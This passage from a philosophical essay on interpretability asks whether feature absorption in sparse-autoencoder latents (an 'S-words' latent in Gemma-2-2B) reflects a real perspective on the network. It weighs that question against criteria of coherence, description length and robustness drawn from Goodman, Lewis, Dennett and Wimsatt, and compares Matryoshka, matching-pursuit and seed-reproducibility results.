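Williams and colleagues also distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that carries information, from its *content*, what that state represents. For "short", the vehicle would be a direction in the activation and the content would be the fact that the word starts with S. Latent 6510 belongs to the instrument researchers use to find vehicles, and is neither vehicle nor content itself. Woodward (1989) draws a similar line in physics between data, which depend on details of the apparatus, and phenomena, which depend on them less closely. A bubble chamber and an electronic detector yield very different data, but physicists took both as evidence for neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles.

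Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five machine-learning papers by their philosophical assumptions. Three treated the structure in networks as something people construct, and none treated it as existing independently in nature. One person's classification of five papers can't show what the field thinks, and these were general works on topics such as explainability, not studies of sparse autoencoders.

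Explicit applications of perspectival realism to interpretability seem to be rare. Williams and colleagues come closest, since the explanatory pluralism they recommend draws on Sandra Mitchell, who also defends a version of perspectivism. Their case for pluralism concerns how fine-grained a decomposition should be, but it doesn't address a single dictionary that is coarse for most words beginning with S and fine for one.

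### Four candidate criteria

The philosophers discussed here did not write about absorption, but their arguments suggest four tests for it. One test draws partly on Chakravartty's later work. According to the summary in Middlebury College's *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs*, he holds that entities can come in different "packages", and that the right package depends on what scientists want to predict or explain. This leaves open whether every grouping counts as a package.

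- The *coherence criterion* accepts a latent as part of a legitimate perspective if people can state the category it tracks without mentioning the dictionary.
- The *robustness criterion*, which follows Hacking and Culp, accepts a claim about the network if it survives a change to a method with different weaknesses.
- The *causal criterion*, which follows Craver and Dan-Cohen's interest in causal chains, asks whether the network itself uses the general feature on the inputs where the general latent is silent.
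- The *own-standards criterion*, which follows Massimi's context of use, asks whether the claims that researchers base on a dictionary are accurate by the standards they accept for it.

Passing one of these tests can't be enough. Mesosomes would have passed the coherence criterion, because a pocket of folded membrane is a clear category.

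## Whether an absorbed latent matches a coherent concept

The coherence criterion supports a short argument that absorption is not a perspective:

1. A genuine perspective sorts inputs by some concept, whether coarse or fine.
2. Latent 6510 fires on S-words except "short" and any others that a more specific latent has taken over. No concept matches this remainder at any level of detail.
3. Therefore the latent does not belong to a genuine perspective.

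The three base64 latents match coherent concepts, because "digits in base64" is as good a concept as "base64". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, comes close to making the argument about absorption. Grindrod gives the example of a latent for women's names that does not fire on "Lily", and concludes that sparsity is an imperfect stand-in for meaning. Accurate reconstruction doesn't change this, because parts can be useful for reconstruction without meaning anything. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and rebuild many words from shared strips, but the strips would have no meaning.

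Without an account of coherence, the claim about the remainder means only that the category looks odd. Nelson Goodman, David Lewis and Peter Gärdenfors each offered such an account. None wrote about sparse autoencoders, so applying their accounts to latent 6510 goes beyond their own claims.

### Grue

Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald seen before *t* fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet people trust only the claim about green. Buckner (2020) explains in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, which named the difference without explaining it.

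The remaining category, S-words except "short", is like "grue" in that the same evidence can fit both it and a more natural category. Suppose the words that most strongly activate latent 6510 are "sun", "seven" and "small". They fit "fires on S-words" and "fires on S-words except 'short'" equally well. Almost anyone would choose the first label, which would be wrong. An odd category can therefore correctly describe a latent, and the dispute is over whether it also describes something in the network.

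Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is defined by two other colors and a date by showing that "green" can look just as contrived. If "bleen" means blue before *t* and green after it, then green things are those that are grue before *t* and bleen after it. The same reversal works for spelling. If "remainder word" and "short" are the basic terms, "starts with S" is defined as "remainder word or 'short'" and becomes the contrived category. An absorbed dictionary has latents for exactly these two basic terms.

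Goodman preferred "green" only because it was *entrenched*, meaning that people had long used it to classify and predict. "Starts with S" has such a record in alphabets, indexes and spelling lessons, while the remainder has none, so by this standard the argument's claim about the remainder holds. But Goodman conceded that entrenchment might reflect historical accident, and human spelling habits are weak evidence about a neural network.

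Latent 6510 detects the remainder, but that doesn't show that the remainder is a concept. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) points out that anyone with a color detector and a clock can likewise observe grueness.

### Natural properties

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others because of how the world is, not because of our habits. A few are perfectly natural, meaning that things which share one really resemble each other. The longer a property's definition has to be in terms of the perfectly natural ones, the less natural it is.

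If we define concepts in terms of letters, "starts with S" has a short definition, but the definition of the remainder needs an exception for every absorbed word. The words in the remainder share nothing that an absorbed word like "short" lacks, except that they are not on the list of exceptions. This supports the coherence argument better than entrenchment does, because it doesn't depend on what people are used to.

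Whether the remainder, "S-word other than 'short'", is a natural concept depends on the starting point. For a neural network, the natural starting point is the features it computes with, and the dispute is about what those features are. If the network had "short" and "other S-word" as separate basic features, which the toy activations cannot rule out, the remainder would be as natural as the network's other features. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* casts doubt on whether naturalness can settle such questions in general, since it is hard to explain why "quark" should be more natural than many grue-like concepts.

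The unabsorbed dictionary's latent for "short" is also odd. Its decoder column contains everything about the word except that it starts with S, and no word fits that description, whereas the column in the absorbed dictionary contains the whole word. Grindrod recalls a similar objection that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against breaking meanings into parts. If "red" means "colored" plus something else, then taking away "colored" should leave a meaning. But nothing could have the leftover property without being colored, so the leftover doesn't seem to be a possible meaning.

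Each dictionary therefore has one component that matches no ordinary concept. In the absorbed dictionary it is the general latent's firing pattern, and in the unabsorbed one it is the specific latent's decoder column. The coherence argument is based only on firing patterns, which may be reasonable, since people usually label latents by what activates them. The decoder column is also less odd if it mostly encodes the meaning "not long", which doesn't involve S.

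### Convex regions

Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions in a space where nearby points are similar. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) defines a natural property as a convex region of a single domain, such as color or taste. A region is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. For example, any shade between two reds is red. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) explain in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that convexity is appealing because a learner who knows two members of a convex category can safely assume that anything between them also belongs.

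Alphabetical order arranges words by spelling in one dimension. Any word between two S-words is also an S-word, so the S-words form a convex region. The remainder includes "shore" and "shot" but not "short", which falls between them, so it is not convex.

In the network's activation space, the result reverses. A ReLU latent fires on all activations on one side of a flat boundary, and Tětková and colleagues note that such half-spaces are convex. At complete absorption, the general latent fires wherever the general feature is stronger than the specific one. If two activations meet that condition, so does every point between them. Subtracting more words tilts the boundary but leaves it flat, so a latent with eighty exceptions also passes the convexity test. So does every other ReLU latent, including meaningless ones, which means the test cannot detect absorption in activation space.

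In TopK dictionaries, even latents unaffected by absorption can fail a convexity test. Suppose only the two largest of three latents, A, B and C, stay active. A is active when their values are 1, 0 and 3, and also when they are 1, 3 and 0. Halfway between, the values are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, and A is inactive. The region where A is active is therefore not convex, whatever concept A tracks.

Tětková and colleagues also use the network's own predictions to test what it treats as one region. They take two activations from the same class, pick ten evenly spaced points between them, run each through the remaining layers, and count how often the prediction stays in that class. The same test could show whether Gemma-2-2B keeps predicting S at points between the activations for "shore" and "short". Nobody seems to have tried it on absorbed words.

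### Categories that people define by exclusion

The premise that every genuine perspective sorts by concepts is too strict, because useful classifications contain leftover categories. The US edition of the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases had code 480.8 for pneumonia due to "other virus not elsewhere classified". In 2003, after the SARS outbreak, it gained a separate code for SARS pneumonia, 480.3. SARS cases then no longer belonged under 480.8, although the disease had not changed. Similarly, latent 6510 stops covering an S-word when that word gets its own latent.

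Few people would call disease coding a distortion for this reason. One explanation is that the code's label includes the exclusion, while a "starts with S" label doesn't. Another is that anyone can recover the total for viral pneumonia by adding up the codes that begin with 480, whereas nothing about the number 1085 links that latent to latent 6510. Doctors also treat "other virus" as a bookkeeping category rather than a disease with its own cause and cure, and it does no harm as long as everyone reads it that way.

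Regular past tenses are a harder case because the category is highly projectible, even though regular English verbs have little in common except that they are not irregular. When "google" became a verb, speakers knew at once that its past tense was "googled". The "-ed" ending is the default wherever no special form blocks it.

Absorption closely resembles the irregular past tense. "Went" expresses both the verb and the past tense in one form, without the usual "-ed", as latent 1085 writes both the word and its first letter. "Went" is still a past tense, so the absence of "-ed" is poor evidence about tense. Latent 6510 can be read as a default, like "-ed", which fits the account in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* of the remainder as one more category. The default is also somewhat projectible, since an S-word without its own latent should usually activate it.

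So the problem with the remainder can't be that it is defined by exclusion. It differs from a grammatical rule in where its exceptions come from. "Went" is irregular because of how people speak English, and every competent grammar lists it. The exceptions to latent 6510 depend on which latents the dictionary learned. Wider dictionaries for Gemma absorbed more tokens, although the network stayed the same. The robustness criterion covers whether two training runs of the same width produce the same exceptions.

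### Patterns and shorter descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether a pattern is real that avoids judging which concepts are respectable. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) considers pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can use fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

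By this test, the remainder is a real pattern in the latent's firings. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, 500 of which start with S, and the latent fires on 420 of those. Naming one token out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so listing all 420 takes about 5,600 bits. Describing them as "tokens that start with S, except the following" requires listing only 80 of the 500 S-tokens at about 9 bits each, for a total of about 720 bits plus a small amount for the rule.

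Dennett also allows for more than one real pattern in the same data. In his example, Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, Brown uses a complicated one and expects few, and both make money betting on the next dot. Similarly, one person could describe latent 6510 as a detector of words starting with S that misses 16 percent of cases, and another could list the misses. But Jones profits only because he allows for the errors, and someone who takes an inactive latent to mean "no S" does not allow for them.

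Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They treat a dictionary as a code for sending activations to somebody else and prefer the one with the shortest total message, a principle called *minimum description length*. Their upper bound on the cost per token is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation's strength and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to name one latent out of $D$. A GPT-2 dictionary with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits of precision costs 1,405 bits per token, or about 21.6 per active latent.

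On this count, absorption saves 21.6 bits each time "short" occurs, because one fewer latent is active. It also lengthens the accurate description of the general latent, from "fires on S-words" to "fires on S-words unless the 'short' latent fires". Naming the "short" latent adds 14.6 bits, but only once, so the saving exceeds the addition the first time the word appears.

The bound overstates the saving because it treats all latents as equally likely to fire. If the receiver knows the frequencies, sending whether a latent fires takes on average

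$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is how often it fires. With the toy frequencies of 25 percent for "starts with S" and 5 percent for "short", and ignoring activation strengths, four ways of sending the same information compare as follows:

| Code | Active latents per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Unabsorbed, each latent sent separately | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Absorbed, each latent sent separately | 0.25 | 1.01 |
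| Unabsorbed, "short" sent only for S-words | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Absorbed, remainder sent only if the word is not "short" | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Absorption now saves only 0.09 bits per token, so it takes about 160 tokens to offset the 14.6 bits that the exception adds to the label. If S-words make up 8 percent of tokens and "short" is one token in 5,000, it takes about 21,000 tokens. Researchers train dictionaries on millions of tokens, so absorption still shortens the message over a whole corpus. But a person studying one latent isn't encoding a corpus and sees only the longer label.

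Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a very similar case with "animal" and "bird". They show that sending "bird" only when "animal" is active always takes fewer bits than sending "bird" and "generic animal" separately, and they present this as a reason to build hierarchical dictionaries. But the saving comes from using the relationship between the two latents. The absorbed latents are also related, because they never fire together, and a code that uses this reaches the same 0.99 bits. Description length is therefore no reason to prefer "starts with S" over the remainder once both codes are as efficient as they can be.

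Grouping latents changes the bit count again. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which uses description length to compare codes for visual concepts, studies dictionaries whose latents come in blocks. The sender names only the active blocks, so naming the latents inside them takes no extra bits. If "starts with S" and "short" shared a block, absorption would no longer save bits on names, although it could still save the bits for one activation's strength.

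Description length counts against the extreme case of a dictionary with a latent for every possible input. Dennett compares this to giving each picture a proper name, which seems short only if one ignores how many names the system needs. By the formula Ayonrinde and colleagues use for GPT-2 sequences of 128 tokens, such a dictionary would need about 2,000 bits per token, more than the 1,405 for the ordinary one. (They print 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The comparison is rough because the ordinary dictionary also loses some information, but it suggests that absorbing a few frequent words can shorten a description while endless splitting lengthens it.

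None of these counts includes the work of understanding a latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that sender and receiver already share the dictionary's weights, so the weights aren't counted. They show that if each latent must stand for one concept and the concepts are perpendicular, the average number of active latents plus the reconstruction error must equal the average number of concepts present. In the toy case, a single-concept dictionary with no reconstruction error therefore needs 0.30 active latents per token, while the absorbed one needs 0.25. In their framework, mixed latents are the best response to concepts that often occur together, not a failure of training.

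Their measure of mixing would be close to zero for latent 1085, the absorbing latent in the Gemma case. It scores each latent as one minus its highest squared cosine with any true concept. The absorbing latent in the toy example scores 0.5. If the probe is accurate, latent 1085's column has a cosine of about 0.99 with a pure "short" direction, so it would score less than 0.02.

Ayonrinde and colleagues come closest to measuring the reader's effort. They require *independent additivity*, which means that a person can understand each latent without checking the others, and they note that any linear decoder has it. An absorbed dictionary meets this requirement for its latents' contributions, which add up correctly on "short", but not for the meaning of an inactive latent, because nobody can interpret the inactivity of latent 6510 without checking latent 1085. According to the Santa Fe Institute,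 the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that compressibility alone does not make a pattern real, and looks instead at how short a program could translate the physical system into the pattern. A program can read "starts with S" from the raw activation with one dot product, but to read it from an absorbed dictionary, it needs the general latent and a list of every latent that has absorbed the letter.

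### Concepts that only the network might have

All of these tests use a human vocabulary or a human reader as the standard at some point, and a network's concepts need not match either. For example, Gemma-2-2B receives "Short" as a single token, not as letters, so it had to learn that this token starts with S. Dennett accepts that creatures with other senses or interests could notice patterns that people miss.

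Buckner makes the case with *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In a famous example, an invisible change to a photo of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers first blamed noise in the training data. Later experiments trained networks only on such altered images, and the networks still did well on ordinary ones, so the strange features carried real information. Buckner compares this to birds that see a fourth primary color. Plumage that looks dull to people can look vivid to these birds because they see a real difference that people miss.

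Buckner doesn't conclude that every inscrutable feature is real, because artifacts can carry information too. For example, when a sudden jump in a signal is approximated by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot can be used to locate the jump, but the approximation is inaccurate there. Similarly, the hole in latent 6510 is informative to someone who knows its cause but misleading to anyone else.

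Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use philosopher Timo Freiesleben's test for whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present in the input, and changing the part must change the concept's role in the output. Latent 6510 fails this test for "starts with S" because it is inactive on "short". It might pass for S-words other than "short". But the test applies to parts of the network, and the latent is part of the sparse autoencoder, so a pass would not show that the network has this narrower concept.

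An unfamiliar category could therefore be the network's own, as the objection holds. The remaining S-words are a poor candidate, because such a category would not lose members when researchers train a wider dictionary on the same activations. A fixed "other S-word" feature would remain possible only if different kinds of dictionaries kept leaving out the same words.

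## Whether absorption survives a change of method

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the classic statement of the robustness criterion in "Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination" (1981). He argued that people have good reason to treat something as real if they can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He recommended trying a variety of methods, looking for what stays the same, finding out how far the agreement extends, and explaining any case where it breaks down. The explanation matters because a result that disappears under a new method could be an artifact of the old method, or something real that the new method destroyed. When mesosomes did not appear in rapidly frozen cells, for example, freezing could in principle have destroyed them.

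Absorption involves two claims that need separate tests. The first, which nobody disputes, is that general latents in sparse autoencoders fail to fire on some inputs they appear to cover. The second is that Gemma-2-2B itself separates "short" from other words that start with S. Defending the absorbed dictionary as a faithful view of the network requires something like the second claim.

### Agreement among similar methods

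At first, absorption looks robust. It appears in dictionaries with an L1 penalty, in TopK dictionaries, and in JumpReLU dictionaries, where each latent learns a threshold below which it stays at zero. *AbsTopK* (2025) adds a design that keeps the activations with the largest absolute size, so a latent can also fire negatively. On the first-letter test, the three designs absorb about equally in Gemma-2-2B (higher means more absorption):

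| Layer | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 14 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Allowing negative activations hardly changes the absorption score. Negative activations might have been expected to help, because in the toy runs with partial absorption, the general latent could make up a shortfall but could not subtract an excess.

Wimsatt warned about this kind of agreement, which he called pseudo-robustness. His example was group selection, the idea that evolution can favor traits because they help whole groups. In many mathematical models, group selection rarely mattered, and their agreement looked like strong evidence. But in 1978 the biologist Michael Wade pointed out that the models shared simplifying assumptions that worked against group selection. Many assumed that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before founding new groups, which erases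 most of the differences between groups.

The sparse autoencoder designs also share assumptions. They all limit how many latents fire or how strongly, and judge only the whole dictionary's reconstruction. The two-feature proof shows that absorption reduces activations under these conditions without harming the reconstruction. Absorption would do this whether or not the network has an "other S-word" category. Even the loss that Tang and colleagues studied, which has no penalty term, uses an activation function to keep most latents at zero. Agreement among these designs is therefore good evidence for this explanation of absorption, but very weak evidence about the network.

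The Gemma Scope dictionaries, which supply much of the evidence on absorption, are less independent than their number suggests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report learning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all of them were trained from the same seed, the number that determines a dictionary's random initial weights.

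### Tying the encoder to the decoder

A more informative test is to change one of the shared assumptions. The simplest change is to tie the encoder and decoder weights, which removed absorption in the toy experiments. But with ten features in nine dimensions, the tied dictionary no longer reconstructed the activations perfectly.

The two-feature case shows what absorption would cost a tied pair of latents. The pair can still reconstruct everything exactly if both directions rotate together by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 45 degrees:

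$$u_1 = \cos\theta\, g - \sin\theta\, s, \qquad u_2 = \sin\theta\, g + \cos\theta\, s.$$

On the input $g$, the two latents fire at $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. On $g + s$, they fire at $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$. The average L1 cost is therefore

$$p_{10}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta) + 2p_{11}\cos\theta.$$

With the toy frequencies, this is 0.30 for the true features ($\theta = 0$) and about 0.35 at 45 degrees. The rotation lowers it slightly for "short" but also makes the second latent fire on all the other S-words, which are four times as common.

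Tying doesn't always protect the general latent. The loss is always lowest at one end of the range, and that end is the 45-degree pair once $p_{11}$ exceeds about 0.71 times $p_{10}$, meaning the specific feature is present on more than about 41 percent of the general feature's inputs. At 45 degrees, the first latent fires only on S-words other than "short", so it misses "short" again. No single word makes up that much of the S-words in ordinary text, but a general feature with one dominant member could be affected.

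Tied weights also have a drawback when features overlap. A separate encoder can subtract interference from neighboring features without adding anything unwanted to the reconstruction, but a tied one can't. Still, tied and untied dictionaries in the toy experiments received the same activations, and only the untied ones had the hole, so the hole depends on the untied encoder's extra freedom and not on the activations alone.

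### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed how training judges the reconstruction. Their design, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and picks several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the largest being the full width. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

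$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert a - \left(W_{dec}^{(m)} f^{(m)} + b_{dec}\right)\right\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

Here $(m)$ restricts the decoder and the activations to the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is an extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing. This extra term is common in other designs too. Versions with an L1 penalty apply that penalty at every size.

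In the two-feature case, suppose the inner level has room for one latent and the outer level for two. The general latent gets the inner place because it leaves less error on its own. Its average error at the inner level is 0.05, from the missing "short" direction, while a latent for $g + s$ would leave 0.20 by missing the other S-words.

Now let the general latent develop a hole of size $\delta$, as in the original proof. On the input $g + s$, the inner level reconstructs only $(1-\delta)g$, so its error rises from 1 to $1 + \delta^2$. The outer level still reconstructs the input perfectly. The hole saves $\lambda\delta$ in penalty at each of the two levels, so the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is proportional to

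$$\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta,$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. With the penalty weight from the four-feature experiment, that is a hole of 0.00003. Under the ordinary loss, the best hole was complete for any positive $\lambda$.

A similar drop occurs in language models. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of width 65,536 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary trained on the same data in the same order. The nested dictionary reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70 percent of their variance instead of 72 percent, and took about 50 percent longer to train.

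In their example from a small network trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one that fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but it kept a female-names latent that still fired on both.

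Bussmann and colleagues conclude that problems like absorption are "artifacts of myopic training objectives". This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that the network has a category of S-words other than "short". If the network had such a category, it should be harder to remove by changing how training scores the dictionary.

### What the nested dictionaries distort instead

The inner level of a Matryoshka dictionary is a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues found that the nested design reduces absorption but mixes correlated features into the general latents. Absorption subtracts the specific features from the general latent's encoder, whereas hedging adds them.

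One way to try to make absorption and hedging cancel is to give each level's loss in a nested dictionary a weight $\beta$. In a toy test, a general feature was present on 25 percent of inputs, and each of three specific features was present on 15 percent of those inputs. The inner level had one latent, for the general feature. That latent showed absorption when the inner loss had no weight and hedging when only the inner loss shaped it. At $\beta = 0.25$ the dictionary was nearly perfect.

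In Gemma-2-2B, they used five levels and set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level about a third of the outermost level's weight, beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka design on several tests and kept absorption low. Larger multiples did better on one test of how well a dictionary isolates unwanted correlations, a result they could not explain. They also found that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of features.

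In the toy data, they could choose $\beta = 0.25$ because they knew the right answer. Nobody knows it for a language model, so a well-balanced dictionary might come from two errors of similar size that cancel for the features in the benchmark but not for others. Hedging is less of a problem than absorption for detecting that "short" starts with S, though, because a hedged general latent still fires on "short".

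### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder more radically, building a sparse autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. The encoder finds the latent whose decoder column best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left for a set number of steps.

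After each subtraction, the remainder of the activation is perpendicular to the column just used. If the encoder picks "starts with S" first, it picks the next latent to fit a remainder that no longer contains the S direction, so training does not push that direction into the next latent's column. This suits hierarchies in which general and specific features point in perpendicular directions.

Costa and colleagues tested this on 11 general and nine specific artificial concepts, with three specific concepts under each of three general ones. ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries showed absorption. A Matryoshka dictionary kept the levels apart but made specific concepts under the same general one look more opposed than they were. Only the matching pursuit dictionary recovered the relations both between and within levels, and it too failed when the specific concepts were very similar to each other.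 Their main tests on trained networks used image and image-text models, where they measured reconstruction and the kinds of latents that appeared.

The two-feature case suggests that matching pursuit removes the pressure toward absorption without creating any pressure against it. On the input $g + s$, a dictionary with columns $g$ and $s$ needs two steps, while an absorbed dictionary, with columns along $g$ and $g + s$, needs one. If the encoder can take two steps, both dictionaries reconstruct the input exactly, so their losses are equal. If it can take only one, the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss.

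Tests on larger artificial datasets give more reason for caution. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a benchmark with known features that are correlated, hierarchical and in superposition. On this benchmark, matching pursuit dictionaries reconstructed the activations better by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features. Costa and colleagues also describe their design as a tool for a particular kind of structure, not as a generally better sparse autoencoder.

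### Whether the new methods are neutral

Matryoshka dictionaries and matching pursuit both favor general latents that stay active alongside specific ones. This is also a bias, and it could produce a hierarchy that the network doesn't have.

In the strict toy case, a network that represents "starts with S" and "short" separately produces the same activations as one with the mutually exclusive features "short" and "other S-word". A Matryoshka dictionary would therefore learn the same latents from both networks, and these would correctly describe only the first. An ordinary dictionary would correctly describe only the second.

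A dictionary without the hole describes the activations about as well, so the activations don't require the hole. But its disappearance doesn't by itself establish that the network represents "starts with S" on "short". Choosing between the two descriptions requires evidence from outside both kinds of dictionary. The linear probe provides some, since it involves no sparsity penalty or nesting, although it does start from human labels. The ablation of latent 1085 provides more.

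### The trouble with splitting

If every latent had to survive a change of method, little of any dictionary would be left. Feature splitting fails this test too. At an L0 of 40, the ordinary dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues tested used an average of three latents per letter, compared with one in the Matryoshka dictionary, so some of the finer latents disappeared along with the holes left by absorption.

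Dorrell shows that splitting has no natural end point either. If an input activates two latents with different decoder columns, a wide enough dictionary can replace them on that input with one latent that points in the input's direction. This always lowers the L1 penalty, for the same reason that one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. With unlimited width, some optimal dictionary has one latent for each input.

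Fewer latents can suffice if many inputs lie on the same ray, a straight line outward from the decoder offset. With a very light penalty, the best offset is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, and only four latents stayed active, one per arm. In the two-feature toy data, 75 percent of the inputs are at zero, so the offset is zero. The remaining inputs lie on two rays, along $g$ and along $g + s$. The dictionary for unlimited width therefore has two latents and is exactly the absorbed dictionary.

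Absorption and endless splitting have a common source, so dismissing absorption because the objective produces it would mean dismissing splitting too. That would go too far, because a split the objective produces can still match a difference in the network. In base64, the split between letters and digits matches a difference in what the network predicts next, which Bricken and colleagues could check without relying on the dictionary. Survival under a change of method therefore works better as a criterion for claims about the network than for latents. The base64 check supports the claim that the network treats lone digits differently from letters, but nothing comparable supports the claim that it treats S-words without their own latent as a group.

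The data matter as well. The GPT-2 dictionary that met Dorrell's condition on web text also met it on English Wikipedia, but not on computer code. On code, a latent that had responded to stray spaces in prose fired on all indentation, including everywhere a second latent fired. That second latent had responded to islands and beaches in ordinary text. The network was the same in each test, so the separation between latents depended on applying the dictionary to familiar text.

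*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, an online post, raises the worry that a latent may reflect the data used to train the autoencoder rather than a feature of the network. If developers train a language model on text without Wikipedia, and researchers then train a sparse autoencoder on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia, the autoencoder may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although the network never had a reason to reserve a direction for it. The post proposes a demanding test in which someone has to tell five real latents from five invented ones by examining the network, without access to the dataset.

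### Different seeds, different latents

Using different random starting weights is a very small change of method, but it changes many of the latents. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order. They paired the latents to make their directions as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder rows and its decoder columns both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 percent were shared for dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 percent for dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these had clear, accurate descriptions, so one run can miss concepts that another finds.

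Absorption probably isn't the main reason dictionaries have few latents in common. Wider dictionaries absorb more and share fewer latents, as one would expect if absorption were the main cause. But letting more latents fire usually reduces absorption, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments it also reduced sharing. Longer training increased sharing, although they expected it to increase absorption. They found no absorption in their own dictionaries, which they trained on the output of feedforward layers, but noted that the absorption measure was designed mainly for the residual stream.

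Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, which urges researchers to prioritize consistency. They matched latents between runs and found an average cosine of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on a language model. That average could include many poor matches, so the result conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose than it seems. In artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK dictionaries recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ordinary dictionaries.

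They also draw on a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary, up to the order and scale of its latents, if every input uses at most $k$ of them. The guarantee requires data with enough different combinations of features, and a strict hierarchy leaves some combinations out. In the toy case, two different dictionaries, one with columns $g$ and $s$ and the other with $g$ and $g + s$, reproduce the activations exactly with at most two latents per input. Their artificial data had randomly chosen features, so it contained no hierarchy that could test the guarantee in this case.

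Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent they counted how many other runs contained a decoder column with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. Many latents came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. They compared several designs at width 16,384:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
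|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The L1 design is the most reproducible here, as Paulo and Belrose also found, and it is the design for which the proof predicts complete absorption. Reproducibility across seeds therefore can't show that an absorbed latent is legitimate, because runs with the same loss can all arrive at the same distortion. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, increasing the training data from 5 million to 50 million tokens also raised the share of closely matching latents from 2 percent to 29 percent, but absorption did not fall steadily.

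Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents pointed in different directions from run to run but together filled much the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. In an artificial test, they placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run but those 20 only about a quarter of the time, because a plane has many equally good sets of directions and each run settled on a different one.

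The columns $g$ and $g + s$ span the same plane as $g$ and $s$, which gives the perspectivist a better defense of absorption than agreement between similar dictionaries does. The plane survives the change from an ordinary to a Matryoshka dictionary, and the two sets of latents are like two coordinate systems for it, so neither is false.

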